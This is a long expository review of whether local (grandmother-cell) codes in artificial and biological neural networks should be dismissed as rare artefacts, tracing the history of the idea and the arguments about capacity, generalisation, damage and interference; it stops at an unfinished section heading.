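# Whether local codes in neural networks should be dismissed as rare artefacts

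## Local codes, distributed codes and the claim in dispute

In a neural network, a local code uses a single unit to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a letter, a word or a person. A distributed code represents the same thing with a pattern over many units, each of which also helps to represent many other things. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have argued for decades about which kind of code brains and artificial networks use. The usual answer has been distributed codes, and researchers who held that view rarely looked closely at units that seemed to be local. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) objected to that habit in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* and concluded that local codes "should not be dismissed out of hand".

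Papers published in 2026 still disagree about local codes. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) opens by calling the one-neuron-per-concept theory naive, and notes that the "grandmother cell", a neuron dedicated to identifying one familiar thing, began as a joke. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) treats the question as fundamental and still open in both neuroscience and artificial intelligence. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report that suppressing a single unit in a language model can remove its recall of one person or place.

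### Units, layers and training

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing elements called units. Each unit has an activation, a number often between 0 and 1. To compute it, the unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the strength of the connection between them (the weight), adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Units are arranged in layers. An input layer receives the data, an output layer gives the answer, and the layers in between are called hidden layers.

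The training program sets the weights by repeatedly presenting an example, comparing the network's output with the right answer, and changing every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody specifies what a hidden unit should respond to, so a researcher has to find out by presenting inputs and recording the unit's activation, much as a neuroscientist records from a neuron, the unit's far more complicated counterpart in the brain.

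### Four units and four items

The standard definitions come from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a chapter of the book that set out parallel distributed processing (PDP), the theory that thinking arises from many simple units working at the same time. In a local representation, each thing has its own computing element, while in a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern over many elements, and each element helps represent many things.

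Four units and four items are enough to show the difference. Each group of digits below lists the activations of units 1 to 4 in order, with 1 for active and 0 for silent.

| Item | Local | Dense distributed | Sparse distributed | All units alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| cat | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| cup | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
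| key | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Average share of units active | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the local code, an active unit 1 is enough to identify the item as the dog. In the dense code, an active unit 1 could mean either the dog or the cat, and a second unit is needed to tell them apart. But the dense code can represent more items, because four on-off units can form sixteen patterns, whereas a local code with four units can represent only four items.

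A sparse code is one in which few units are active for any one input. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, measure sparseness as the average share of units that are active, and put local codes at the low extreme of that scale. But a low share does not make a code local. The third code in the table has the same average as the local one, and still no unit in it picks out a single item: unit 1 is active for dog and cat, unit 2 for cat and cup, and the key corresponds to silence. (With only four units the example has to be crude. Large populations can be much sparser and still distributed.)

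Selective units do not guarantee a sparse code either. In the last column, every unit responds only to the dog, so each is maximally selective. Yet the dog activates all of them, and the network cannot tell the other three items apart. Units can be selective without the code being sparse because selectivity concerns one unit's responses across many inputs, while sparseness concerns the responses of many units to one input. Foldiak and Endres use perfectly correlated units like these as their counterexample. Overlap between patterns is also a problem in real recordings, because strong correlations between the responses to different stimuli can mimic the statistics of a sparse code. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, therefore checked for such correlations in data from several areas of macaque cortex.

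In the dense column, unit 1 is active for both animals and inactive for both objects. It would therefore work as an animal detector, even though it does not identify any of the four items individually.

### Local for letters, distributed for words

Whether a unit is local therefore depends on what it is supposed to identify. The usual illustration is the interactive activation model of word reading. *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1981) introduced it to explain why people identify a briefly shown letter more accurately when it is part of a word than when it appears alone. The model has three layers. Feature units detect the strokes that make up a letter. Letter units stand for one letter in one of four positions, so an initial T and a final T have separate units. Word units stand for whole words, and there were 1,179 of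 them, all for four-letter words.

Units that fit together excite each other. The unit for an initial T excites the unit for TIME, which feeds activation back to it. A letter unit inhibits the words that do not contain it, and all the word units inhibit one another, since four letters can spell only one word at a time. In one run, McClelland and Rumelhart gave the program the word WORK with the last letter partly missing, so that it could be K or R. The WORK unit's activation rose to about 0.8. The WORD unit's activation also rose at first, but competition from the WORK unit then pushed it below its resting level. Feedback from the WORK unit raised the K unit's activation above the R unit's, so the model settled on the right letter.

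The word TIME activates four letter units in the model, each of which is also active for many other words. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, conclude that the letter layer is local for letters and distributed for words. They write that a representation is local or distributed "only relative to a specific set of entities". Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, considers the whole model local because every unit, whether it stands for a stroke, a letter or a word, has a meaning that does not depend on the state of the other units.

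The two readings agree about what every unit does but differ over whether "local" describes a unit by itself or a unit together with a set of things. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, give a reason to prefer the second. If a local unit is one whose preferred input has a meaningful label, they argue, then inventing new words is enough to turn a distributed code into a local one. Unit 2 in the dense column, which responds to dog and cup, would become local once somebody coined a name for the pair. The problem shrinks if the researcher has to name the category before looking at the unit. Spratling and Johnson also point out that simply counting active units would make the same network's code local for one input and distributed for another. A network with one unit per letter responds to a single letter with one active unit and to two letters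 with two.

The brief rise of WORD also shows that a unit responds somewhat to things that resemble its own item, even in a model designed to be local. A criterion for local coding therefore shouldn't require a unit to be silent for everything else. Gale and colleagues instead count a unit as selective for a category if every member of the category activates it more than every non-member does, or if every member activates it less. A unit either passes or fails this test, and they use "selectivity" for how far it passes, measured as the gap between the two sets of activations.

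### The argument of 2018

Gale and colleagues start from the PDP view that networks learn distributed codes. They say researchers held this view so strongly that few analysed single units to check it. But local codes had turned up in three fields. In psychology, PDP models learned them when trained to keep several items active at once. In neuroscience, researchers found neurons that fired to pictures of one person. In computer science, a text-processing network developed a unit that tracked quotation marks. Gale and colleagues add simulations in which local codes appeared in simple networks under some training conditions and not others. They conclude that nobody should dismiss local codes out of hand.

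Plaut and McClelland had already rejected the first premise, at least as a description of PDP. They say PDP does not specify how many units should be active for a given thing, or how similar the things that activate one unit should be. The aim is to let learning discover the representations. They expect sparser activity in tasks such as recognising faces and words, where similar inputs often need quite different responses, than in tasks where similar inputs need similar outputs. They add that PDP locates knowledge in the weights, not in the pattern of activity. If they are right, the first premise describes a common but mistaken belief about PDP. The argument can accommodate this correction, because the belief itself kept people from recording single units.

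Gale and colleagues correctly observe that one clear local code refutes the idea that networks have none. This is a weak conclusion, though, because a single example doesn't show how a network does most of its processing.

Roy argues that the brain uses local codes widely, from the earliest stages of sensory processing onwards. He says this goes further than the positions of Bowers and of Mike Page, another psychologist who defends local codes. His evidence includes cells early in the visual system that respond to edges at a particular angle. Those cells count as local if the only test is whether a cell's activity has a meaning by itself. But many objects share the same edge, so a cell tuned to edges is not a local code for objects, just as the T unit is not a local code for words. Much of Roy's conclusion seems to depend on using such a broad definition.

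Bowers himself defends an intermediate position in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* (2017). He thinks it is a serious possibility that some neurons selectively represent familiar categories, such as known faces, words and kinds of object. Such a neuron may respond weakly to similar things, and recognition happens when its firing passes a threshold. He complains that critics keep refuting a theory nobody ever held, in which there is a cell for every possible face. The 2018 conclusion does not depend on his hypothesis or Roy's, and even if it is true, it gives Roy's very little support.

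### Rare, or an artefact?

Gale and colleagues usually found that between 0 and 10 per cent of a network's hidden units were local. Such units are rare, but whether they are artefacts depends on why they are there, not on how many there are. A network with 1,000 hidden units and ten categories to tell apart needs only ten local units, 1 per cent of the layer, to have one for each category. Artefacts can also be common. If a training task forced every hidden unit to be local, those units would be a poor guide to what networks do under other conditions.

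An apparently local unit could be an artefact for at least five reasons: it arose by chance, the measure or threshold was lenient, too few stimuli were tested, the task was bound to produce it, or it is a by-product that has no function in the network.

Chance is the easiest to assess. In the standard 2018 simulations, a network learned 500 input patterns, 50 in each of ten classes. If a unit's activations fell in random order, the probability that all 50 members of a given class would rank above the other 450 patterns would be on the order of 10<sup>-70</sup>, and searching through thousands of units would barely raise it. But members of a class resemble one another, and even a unit with random weights will tend to give them similar activations, so untrained networks are a fairer comparison than randomly ordered activations.

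Lenient measures are a more serious threat. Suppose that a unit's activation averages 0.6 for dogs and 0.2 for everything else, but a few cats drive it to 0.9. A measure based on averages would rate the unit as selective for dogs, even though its activation would not reveal whether a dog was present. The strict criterion excludes this unit but can still admit trivial cases, such as a unit whose lowest activation for a dog is only 0.001 above its highest for a cat. Gale and colleagues therefore counted a unit as local only if this gap exceeded 0.05.

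A test can also include too few stimuli. The best-known example in neuroscience is a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Gale and colleagues note that the patient saw roughly 100 images, and that a later estimate was that between 50 and 150 others would also have driven the cell. Plaut and McClelland go further, arguing that nobody can establish that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible things. Small artificial networks largely avoid this problem because a researcher can present every pattern in the training set, but someone still has to decide which inputs count. Gale and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to treat blue sky as a sign of tanks. If the test included no pictures of blue sky without a tank, a unit for sky would look just like a unit for tanks.

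Sometimes the experimenter builds in the local code. The interactive activation model is the extreme case, since its designers assigned a unit to each word by hand, so finding word units in it is not a discovery. A milder case is a network trained with one output unit per category. It already has a local code at its output, which might induce another in the hidden layer. To avoid this, Gale and colleagues mostly trained their networks to produce patterns spread over 50 output units. However, the inputs for all members of a class shared a block of identical digits, a short-cut that a single hidden unit could learn to detect. How far their results apply to other networks depends partly on whether real categories offer similar short-cuts.

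Finally, a unit may track a category accurately even though the rest of the network doesn't use it. Recording its activations alone cannot rule this out, because a useless unit and an essential one can have identical activations. The researcher has to switch the unit off, or force it on, and see what errors result. In the interactive activation model, the outcome is known in advance. Plaut and McClelland observe that the information that TIME is a word is stored entirely in the connections between one word unit and its letters, and that without that unit TIME is just a string of letters.

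## How local codes came to be dismissed

In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that single neurons stand for familiar things such as a known face. About two years later a lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made up a comic story about such neurons, and the joke became much better known than the proposal. Psychologists found a separate reason to doubt local codes in the 1980s, when networks began to learn tasks without anyone assigning a unit to each item. Neither doubt began with an experiment that had looked for local codes and failed to find them.

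### A proposal and a joke

Konorski called his cells gnostic neurons. Gross (2002) describes the theory and its origins in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*. Konorski expected the cortex to have separate fields for faces, emotional expressions, places and other categories, so that damage to one field would leave a patient unable to recognise things in that category. He was extending the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found that cells at successive stages of the visual cortex respond to increasingly specific patterns. He also knew that monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, a region low on the side of the brain, have trouble telling visual patterns apart, and he had seen patients who could no longer recognise certain kinds of thing.

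Lesions are better evidence for the fields than for the neurons, since they destroy a great many cells at once. Still, it was a serious proposal with evidence behind it, and researchers neglected it rather than refuting it. Gross, who reviewed the book warmly in *Science*, says that for at least ten years almost everyone who cited it did so for its ideas about learning.

The joke came from Jerry Lettvin, who studied the frog's visual system at MIT. In his story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, however she appears. He removes them all from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still knows what a mother is but loses the concept of his own mother, and the surgeon moves on to study grandmother cells.

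The name "grandmother cell" spread quickly in the early 1970s, but Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, notes that few people knew where it came from until the mid-1990s, when Lettvin wrote the story down in a letter. The funny name circulated without a definition. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Grandmother Neuron* (1989) recalls it as a joke that had gone around the profession some fifteen years before.

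The physiologist Horace Barlow also criticised grandmother cells without defining them, in a 1972 article that proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. According to Gross, he objected that what we see varies in too many ways for one cell to represent it. Barlow suggested that a small number of "cardinal" cells represent it together. In 1890 William James had imagined a "pontifical" cell, a single cell to which consciousness is attached, and Barlow's name is a response to it, since cardinals rank below a pope and there are more of them.

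Plaut and McClelland date the general rejection of grandmother cells from Barlow's article, while Bowers lists it among the papers that show such cells to be plausible. Each has a case, because Barlow gave up the idea that a single cell represents what we perceive but kept the idea that a few very selective cells do. His argument was theoretical, and there was little data to support any view. In a 1979 passage that Barwich quotes, Hubel and Wiesel doubted that a cell for one's grandmother exists but admitted to having "no good alternative to offer".

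### The hand cell

Some data existed by then. In 1969 Gross and two colleagues reported that a few neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys responded selectively to complex shapes, including the silhouette of a hand. Gross thinks they noticed this partly because they knew Konorski's theory. People were also discussing grandmother cells at the time. Gross recalls in his autobiography that Lettvin's frog laboratory was near his in a "temporary" wooden building at MIT.

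*Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque* (Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender, 1972), the fuller report, covers 263 neurons from 17 anaesthetised monkeys. The standard stimuli were slits of light one degree wide and dark cardboard shapes that the experimenters moved by hand behind a screen. They introduced irregular and highly complex shapes only after several experiments. They could easily have missed a neuron tuned to hands in the first animals, and any laboratory that tested only with bars and edges would have missed it.

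According to Gross, other laboratories began to replicate and extend these findings only about ten years later. Disbelief may have contributed to the delay, but his history suggests another reason as well. Most researchers who recorded from the visual system in the 1960s had never heard of inferior temporal cortex and did not know that it was visual. The delay is not evidence against the cells, because nobody had tried to find them and failed.

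Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984) described their study, *Stimulus-selective properties of inferior temporal neurons in the macaque*, as the first systematic survey to use both simple stimuli and complex ones such as models of flowers, snakes, hands and faces. Many of the responsive neurons responded well to nearly every stimulus. Most did not look like detectors for complex objects, but a separate population responded selectively to faces. Gross, whose laboratory took part in the work, concluded that even the most selective face cells usually respond to a variety of individual faces, and that a group of them probably identifies each person. By the mid-1980s, then, there was evidence against the view that inferior temporal cortex consists mostly of object detectors, but it left open whether a minority of cells, there or elsewhere, stood for single familiar things.

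### Distributed codes become the standard view

Psychologists adopted distributed codes through models. When the two PDP volumes appeared in 1986, local codes were still the obvious option, and the chapter that defined both kinds of code introduced distributed codes as "less familiar and harder to think about". Within about twenty years, distributed codes had become the obvious option instead.

Page, one of the few psychologists who resisted the dismissal of local codes, blames much of it on backpropagation, the standard method of working out how much each weight in a network contributed to the error. Networks trained this way did not usually develop hidden units for single words, and modellers took this as a reason to do without such units. In 2000 Page replied with a long article subtitled "a localist manifesto". *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices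 and complementary learning* (Page, 2017) restates its position, which is milder than "manifesto" suggests. Page defended models in which every familiar item of some type, such as every known word, has at least one unit that responds to it more than to anything else. He did not reject distributed codes in general, only "thoroughgoing" distributed representation, the view that a model of word recognition should contain no word units at all.

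The claim that trained networks lack local codes had rarely been tested. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, counts only a handful of studies in thirty years that recorded from single units in PDP networks, and credits the first, in 1995, to Berkeley and colleagues. Berkeley's group plotted each hidden unit's response to every input. When the output of the units rose and then fell again as their input increased, the networks learned some local codes, including a unit that detected the word "or" in logic problems. With the S-shaped response function that PDP models normally use, the group found none. This is fair evidence for the standard view, but it came nine years after the PDP volumes and from one set of tasks. The study also showed that whether networks learn local codes depends on the type of unit.

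Bowers (2009) brought the two histories together in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*. He attributed to PDP theories the claim that mind and brain code knowledge in a distributed manner, and argued that recordings from brains are compatible with local codes. The science writer Zimmer (2009) reported in *Discover* that most neuroscientists still thought grandmother cells as fictional as Lettvin's surgeon. One argument in his article is that a program that recognises faces has no single processor that responds to one face and is solely responsible for recognising it. He compares the processors to a football crowd holding up coloured squares to make a picture. The comparison illustrates a distributed code well, but few people had recorded from the units of a trained network to find out whether it works that way.

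Two comments followed in 2010, with a reply from Bowers. Plaut and McClelland wrote one, and Quian Quiroga and Kreiman wrote the other, *Measuring sparseness in the brain*. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman had recorded strikingly selective neurons in patients but did not regard them as grandmother cells.

### Is PDP theory committed to uninterpretable units?

Bowers needed PDP theory to include a claim that a local unit could contradict. In 2009 he wrote that many researchers consider dense distributed coding a core claim of PDP, and he cited himself, Page, John Hummel, Simon Thorpe, Jeffrey Elman and Paul Smolensky. In such a code, many units are active for each item and each unit responds to unrelated things.

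Plaut and McClelland replied that PDP aims to discover codes and takes no stand on how many units are active. They also reviewed the researchers Bowers had cited. The first four are advocates of local codes. Plaut and McClelland say the other two, Elman and Smolensky, never held that units must be uninterpretable, only that it makes no difference to the theory whether they are. If that is right, Bowers had mainly shown that opponents of PDP theory agree about what it claims.

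The 1986 definition doesn't settle the matter in his favour either, because it defines a distributed code without predicting that every trained network will use one. Plaut and McClelland also explain why a network might tend to develop one kind of unit or another. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, so if it responds to one pattern it will tend to respond to similar ones. Tasks such as recognising faces weaken this tendency, because the weights have to grow large enough to overcome the similarity. Plaut and McClelland therefore describe codes on two continuous scales, the number of active units and how closely related the things that activate each unit are.

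But they are less neutral than this suggests. They call the space that those two scales describe a space of distributed representations, and they conclude that the brain's codes are "unlikely to be localist in nature". They also say that a model's patterns should have the same similarities to one another as the brain's patterns do, which seems to them more important than whether its individual units make sense. Someone who thinks that way can allow for local units but has no particular reason to look for them, which may explain the neglect of local codes better than any doctrine against them does.

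Whether a single local unit refutes PDP theory therefore depends on what the theory is. One unit is enough to refute the claim that networks never learn local codes, but few people seem to have defended that claim, and even Bowers wrote in 2009 that it would take "many" such models to falsify the assumption. If the theory is only that networks and brains store most of their knowledge in distributed form, a critic needs to count local units across layers, tasks and categories. If the theory is that networks learn whatever code the task favours, no count could refute it, because a local unit would just be one of the things a network had learned.

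That last version is safe from counterexamples because it permits any code, but it therefore gives nobody grounds to ignore a local unit when one is found. Gale and colleagues (2018) argue only that such units should not be ignored. The opposite camp faces a similar asymmetry. By Page's definition, a model is localist only if every familiar item of the relevant type has its own local unit. One local unit is therefore not enough, and a single known word without its own unit would disqualify a model of word recognition.

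By 2017 Bowers had new evidence from deep networks, which have many hidden layers, descend from PDP models and usually learn by the same procedure. Computer scientists had begun to examine the units of these networks in large numbers, and Bowers reports that dozens of studies found highly selective ones. He uses the discovery argument to defend local codes, reasoning that if the codes that networks learn show what is useful for a task, as Plaut and McClelland hold, then local codes must be useful for some tasks. This reasoning is sound up to a point, but a code can also appear because of the learning procedure or the type of unit, as Berkeley's result suggests. The evidence is more mixed than "dozens of studies" implies. Many of the studies generated the image that most excites a unit, and Bowers acknowledges that these mostly examined output units, whose selectivity the designer builds in.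 His test for a local unit, that it is "most active to one meaningful category", is also looser than the strict local criterion, because it leaves open whether every member of the category must excite the unit more than every non-member does.

(The same article argues that networks need symbols, meaning parts that keep their identity when they are recombined, in order to generalise well. That is a separate dispute, and a network could have local codes without symbols.)

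### The charge that critics attack a straw man

Bowers complains that critics of local codes refute a theory nobody ever held. In this caricature, each thing has a single neuron with no spare copies, that neuron responds to nothing else, and there are neurons even for things the person has never seen.

The record supports Bowers's point that local codes can include redundant copies. In Lettvin's story, the surgeon had to remove 18,000 cells, and Gross's definition allows for many grandmother cells, so losing one or two need not matter. Gross, who has no stake in Bowers's argument, also observes that textbooks often use the grandmother cell as a straw man to introduce the alternative. However, the critics of 2010 did not overlook redundant copies. Plaut and McClelland say explicitly that most localist theories assume them.

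The idea that a local cell should respond only to the thing it stands for has done more damage, because it has affected how researchers interpret data. Page examines a much-cited 1996 analysis by Abbott, Rolls and Tovee, who recorded from 14 face-responsive neurons in monkeys. They found that the number of faces they could tell apart from the neurons' responses grew exponentially with the number of neurons they included, and concluded that the code was "truly distributed". Page answers that local cells would give the same result. A cell for his great-aunt would respond quite strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to a huge wrestler called Giant Haystacks. It would therefore help to tell those two apart even though it stands for neither, and each further cell would add information. He simulated a network with one unit per face, using measurements from 110 photographs,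 and reproduced the pattern in the monkey data. One of the main findings cited against local codes therefore fits both theories, although this does not show that monkeys have local codes for faces.

The most recent dismissal of local codes relied on unfamiliar stimuli. In 2017 Chang and Tsao reported that about 200 neurons in monkeys' face areas could together specify a human face, with each neuron tuned to a direction in a 50-dimensional space of facial features. They presented this as evidence against cells for individual faces. Bowers objects that the monkeys did not know the people in the pictures, and that grandmother cells are supposed to identify only what one already knows. In an interview he quotes, Tsao argued that a brain cannot hold six billion cells for the six billion people on earth. This is true but irrelevant, because a brain would need such cells only for the people it knows.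 Bowers, Martin and Gale later devoted an article to this objection, *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*.

It is a good objection to that experiment, but it would become an evasion if defenders used it against every negative result. Bowers has made a related argument in response to findings of a distributed code in one brain area, saying that a later area might still use a local one. Page, who is on Bowers's side, calls this argument valid but "somewhat unsatisfactory", since anyone could always say that their preferred code is somewhere else.

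Bowers also takes the straw man charge too far. He says Plaut and McClelland reject grandmother cells because there are too few neurons to code for every experience, down to a particular tulip in a vase on McClelland's dining table. Plaut and McClelland do mention the tulip, but they don't argue from a shortage of neurons. They also consider units for whole classes of familiar objects, which is the version Bowers defends, and object that nobody can say which distinctions should get their own unit. This is a real problem for his theory, and the straw man charge does not answer it.

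Some of the confusion comes from the theory's defenders, who disagree about whether it concerns individuals or categories. In 2017 Bowers edited a special issue of *Language, Cognition and Neuroscience* on the evidence for and against grandmother cells. In that issue, the psychologist Max Coltheart argued that a grandmother cell responds to one specific individual, and that a cell for a category is by definition not a grandmother cell. He repeated the point in a comment under the post in which Bowers had called one's grandmother a "familiar category". Critics can therefore hardly avoid attacking a version of the theory that one of its defenders does not hold.

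### Grandmother cells without a job

Thomas and French (2016) replied in the same special issue with *Grandmother cells*, which appeared online ahead of the issue. They accept that very selective neurons exist and that Bowers is right about the caricatures, but they deny that such neurons do anything. They compare them to a small lamp on a machine that measures a customer's health and serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. The lamp turns a different colour for each dish, so it indicates perfectly what the machine will serve, but removing it would not change what is served.

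Thomas and French describe three ways in which a brain could contain grandmother cells. The cells might have no connection to the neurons that produce behaviour. They might be a bottleneck through which nearly all the information about one's grandmother has to pass, the only case in which recognition would depend on them. Or they might contribute to behaviour alongside a larger distributed population that would be sufficient without them. Thomas and French think the last arrangement is the most likely.

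Their main evidence is a study that Thomas published with Van Hulle and Vogels in 2002. An experimenter recorded from 219 neurons in inferior temporal cortex while trained monkeys sorted about 400 pictures into trees and non-trees. A program that groups similar patterns could then tell from the recordings, 83 per cent of the time, which kind of picture the monkey had seen. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded to only one category made no significant difference, but the program became much less accurate without 49 neurons that responded to both categories and preferred one.

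The study shows that a broadly tuned population can carry enough information to sort trees from other things, so a local code is unnecessary for this task. It doesn't show that such a code would go unused, or that selective neurons have no function. The experimenters deleted the selective neurons from a data set and left the monkeys' brains intact, so they learned what information the remaining recordings contained, not what the monkeys used. Also, none of the selective neurons responded to every picture in its preferred category, so none could have been a local code for "tree".

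Their second argument comes from brain damage. If recognition depended on grandmother cells, some patients should lose the ability to recognise one person or one kind of object and keep the rest, but Thomas and French know of no such case. In a review of 79 case studies, patients had lost broad classes, mostly of living things. Narrow losses might not occur if the copies of each cell were scattered, because no small injury would destroy them all. Thomas and French answer that the cortex groups neurons with similar preferences, so the small, local damage of early Alzheimer's disease should sometimes remove one cluster. But if neurons are grouped this way, the neighbours of the grandmother cells would be cells for similar people, and the damage would destroy those too. Broad losses should therefore occur under either theory. The lack of narrow losses is evidence against a small, isolated bottleneck,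 but otherwise does little to decide between the theories.

The reply nevertheless improved the debate, because it replaced the question of whether such cells exist with the question of whether they matter.

### A failure that nobody disproved

Barwich, a historian and philosopher of science, treats the grandmother cell as an unusual kind of failure, an idea that neuroscience has "not disproved but mainly forgotten". In her view, it served in the 1960s and 1970s as a placeholder for the findings that cells are selective, that similar cells cluster, and that signals converge from one stage of vision to the next. But nobody turned the metaphor into a precisely defined term. It remained unclear whether such a cell should respond to sounds and smells as well as sights, and whether it stood for one's own grandmother or for grandmothers in general.

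She thinks scientists may reasonably abandon an idea of this kind without refuting it if it has stopped producing good questions and an alternative has started to. Her alternative is sparse coding, in which a small group of neurons responds to each thing, and each neuron responds to several things determined by learned associations. As evidence of the change, she plots how often the two terms appear in books. She also accuses Roy, a reviewer of her article, of preserving the idea of grandmother cells by adjusting their definition to fit new observations.

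Her criticism of Roy is fair, because much of his case depends on a broad definition. Her main contrast is less secure. Sparse codes can be local or distributed, so the success of sparse coding doesn't by itself count against local codes, and how often a phrase is used shows only how fashionable it is. She separates grandmother cells, which she ties to a strict hierarchy of visual stages, from Konorski's gnostic neurons, which she finds closer to sparse coding. But Konorski derived his neurons from that same hierarchy, and Gross considers the two ideas virtually identical.

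Barwich grants that her analysis does not rule out finding grandmother cells in the future, and *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, from 2026, still treats the question as open. Barwich's account supports Gale and colleagues on the history, since it describes researchers losing interest in an idea they had never properly defined or tested. It also suggests that, to revive that interest, defenders of local codes would need a definition fixed in advance and a reason to think that the units serve a function.

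## Arguments from theory and from models of behaviour

Theorists have looked for a function for local codes by working out what such codes would do well or badly. The arguments for distributed codes are that they store more, cope better with new cases and survive damage. The main argument for local codes is that they keep memories apart, both over a lifetime and during the few seconds someone holds a list in mind.

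### Capacity

With 100 on-off units, a local code can represent 100 things. If each thing instead activates five of the units, there are 75,287,520 possible patterns. Capacity grows linearly with the number of units in a local code and exponentially in a distributed one. Page reports that Abbott, Rolls and Tovee estimated from their monkey recordings that N neurons can represent about 3 × 2<sup>0.4N</sup> faces at 50 per cent accuracy, which is more than three trillion faces for 100 neurons.

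Nobody needs to recognise three trillion faces, so the difference in capacity matters only if a local code would run out of units for what a person does need to store. Suppose someone knows 100,000 words, faces and kinds of object. Plaut and McClelland cite a figure of about a billion neurons for the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of the brain that is important for memory. A tenth of those neurons could give each of the 100,000 things a thousand neurons of its own.

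A distributed code can't safely use all its patterns either. Each of the 75 million patterns has 475 neighbours that share four of its five units, and a single faulty unit could make two neighbours hard to tell apart. If no two patterns may share more than one unit, fewer than 500 can be used, because 100 units form only 4,950 pairs and each pattern uses up ten of them. That is still several times what the local code can hold.

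The argument is stronger when it starts from measured activity. Plaut and McClelland cite an estimate, based on recordings from patients, that each familiar thing activates about two in every thousand neurons in the medial temporal lobe, or about two million neurons. If each neuron stood for only one thing, a billion neurons could represent only 500 things. They use this arithmetic to correct Bowers, who had suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli that drive a typical neuron might all be of the same person. A defender of local codes can answer that many of the two million neurons stand for other, similar things and respond weakly. This is possible, but then a count of active neurons cannot show which ones are the local units.

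### Generalisation

In a distributed code, similar things have overlapping patterns, so what a network learns about one carries over to the others. In the dense code for four items described earlier, the dog and the cat share unit 1. If training on dogs alone strengthens the connection from that unit to an output for "breathes", the cat's pattern will also partly activate that output. If each animal had its own unit and no units were shared, training on dogs would not affect the output for cats.

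In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out their theory of complementary learning systems. They proposed that the cortex uses distributed codes to generalise, while the hippocampus, a structure in the medial temporal lobe, uses sparse and selective codes to learn quickly.

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, reply that some local models generalise too. Their example is the dual-route model of reading aloud by Max Coltheart and others. It pronounces an invented word such as BLAP by applying letter-to-sound rules one after another, each with its own unit. The new word activates letter units that familiar words also use, and Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap makes generalisation possible. But letter units are a distributed code for words. The example shows that units with a recognisable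 meaning can support generalisation, but it gives no reason to think a network could generalise without overlap.

Local units don't guarantee generalisation, either. Bowers discusses a network that learns to recognise COW from a C in first position, an O in second and a W in third. Shown PINKCOW, it fails to recognise COW, because the C is now in fifth position and activates a different unit. The interactive activation model also has separate letter units for each position, so it has the same limitation. Bowers's remedy is a letter unit that works in any position. Generalisation depends on whether the units stand for parts that recur in new cases, and units in either kind of code may or may not do that.

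### Damage

A distributed network that loses a few units usually becomes slightly worse at many things, which psychologists call graceful degradation. If a single unit stood for a face, losing that unit would mean losing the face. Page calls this "graceless degradation", a term borrowed from Coltheart, and says that spare copies of each unit would prevent it. If damage destroyed a tenth of all units at random, a face with one unit would have a one in ten chance of being lost, while a face with three would have a one in a thousand chance. Keeping three copies of everything would cut the capacity of 100 units from 100 things to 33, a serious loss in a small network but a trivial one in a brain.

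Copies can also make the decline gradual. If the next layer adds up the copies' activations, each lost copy weakens the response a little, and the network becomes slower or less certain before it fails. Gradual decline therefore fits both kinds of code. Only a sudden loss of one familiar thing, which Thomas and French looked for in patients, would favour local codes.

### Interference between memories

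The overlap that helps a network generalise can also make it forget. In the earlier dense code, the dog activates units 1 and 2 and the cat activates units 1 and 3. An output unit should be 1 for animals that bark, and the network has learned this for the dog, with a weight of 0.5 from each of the dog's two units. The network is then trained to give 0 for the cat. At first it gives 0.5, through unit 1, and training corrects the error by lowering the weights from units 1 and 3 by 0.25 each. The output for the cat is now 0, but the output for the dog has fallen from 1 to 0.75. In a local code the two animals use different weights, so training on the cat does not change the output for the dog.

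Larger networks can lose most of what they had learned in this way. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989, and psychologists call it catastrophic interference. Bowers and colleagues trace the remedy to David Marr, who suggested in 1971 that the hippocampus stores memories in a very sparse format, so that adding a new memory barely changes the old ones.

A network with overlapping patterns can avoid the problem if it learns slowly. When the lessons about the dog and the cat alternate, the weights settle at values that are right for both. Plaut and McClelland, replying to Page in 2000, describe both sides of this: networks trained by backpropagation discover useful representations when the lessons are gradual and mixed together, and they forget catastrophically when the lessons come one after another. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the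 brain needs a fast hippocampus because the cortex has to learn slowly. (That follows only if the cortex learns in much the same way as these networks do.)

Both sides therefore accept some form of Marr's argument for the hippocampus. But the argument supports using patterns that overlap little, and these need not be local. A network of 100 units with five active in each pattern could represent 20 patterns with no units in common, and many more if some patterns shared a unit. A sparse distributed code may thus avoid enough interference, even if it does not avoid all of it as a local code does.

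### The superposition catastrophe

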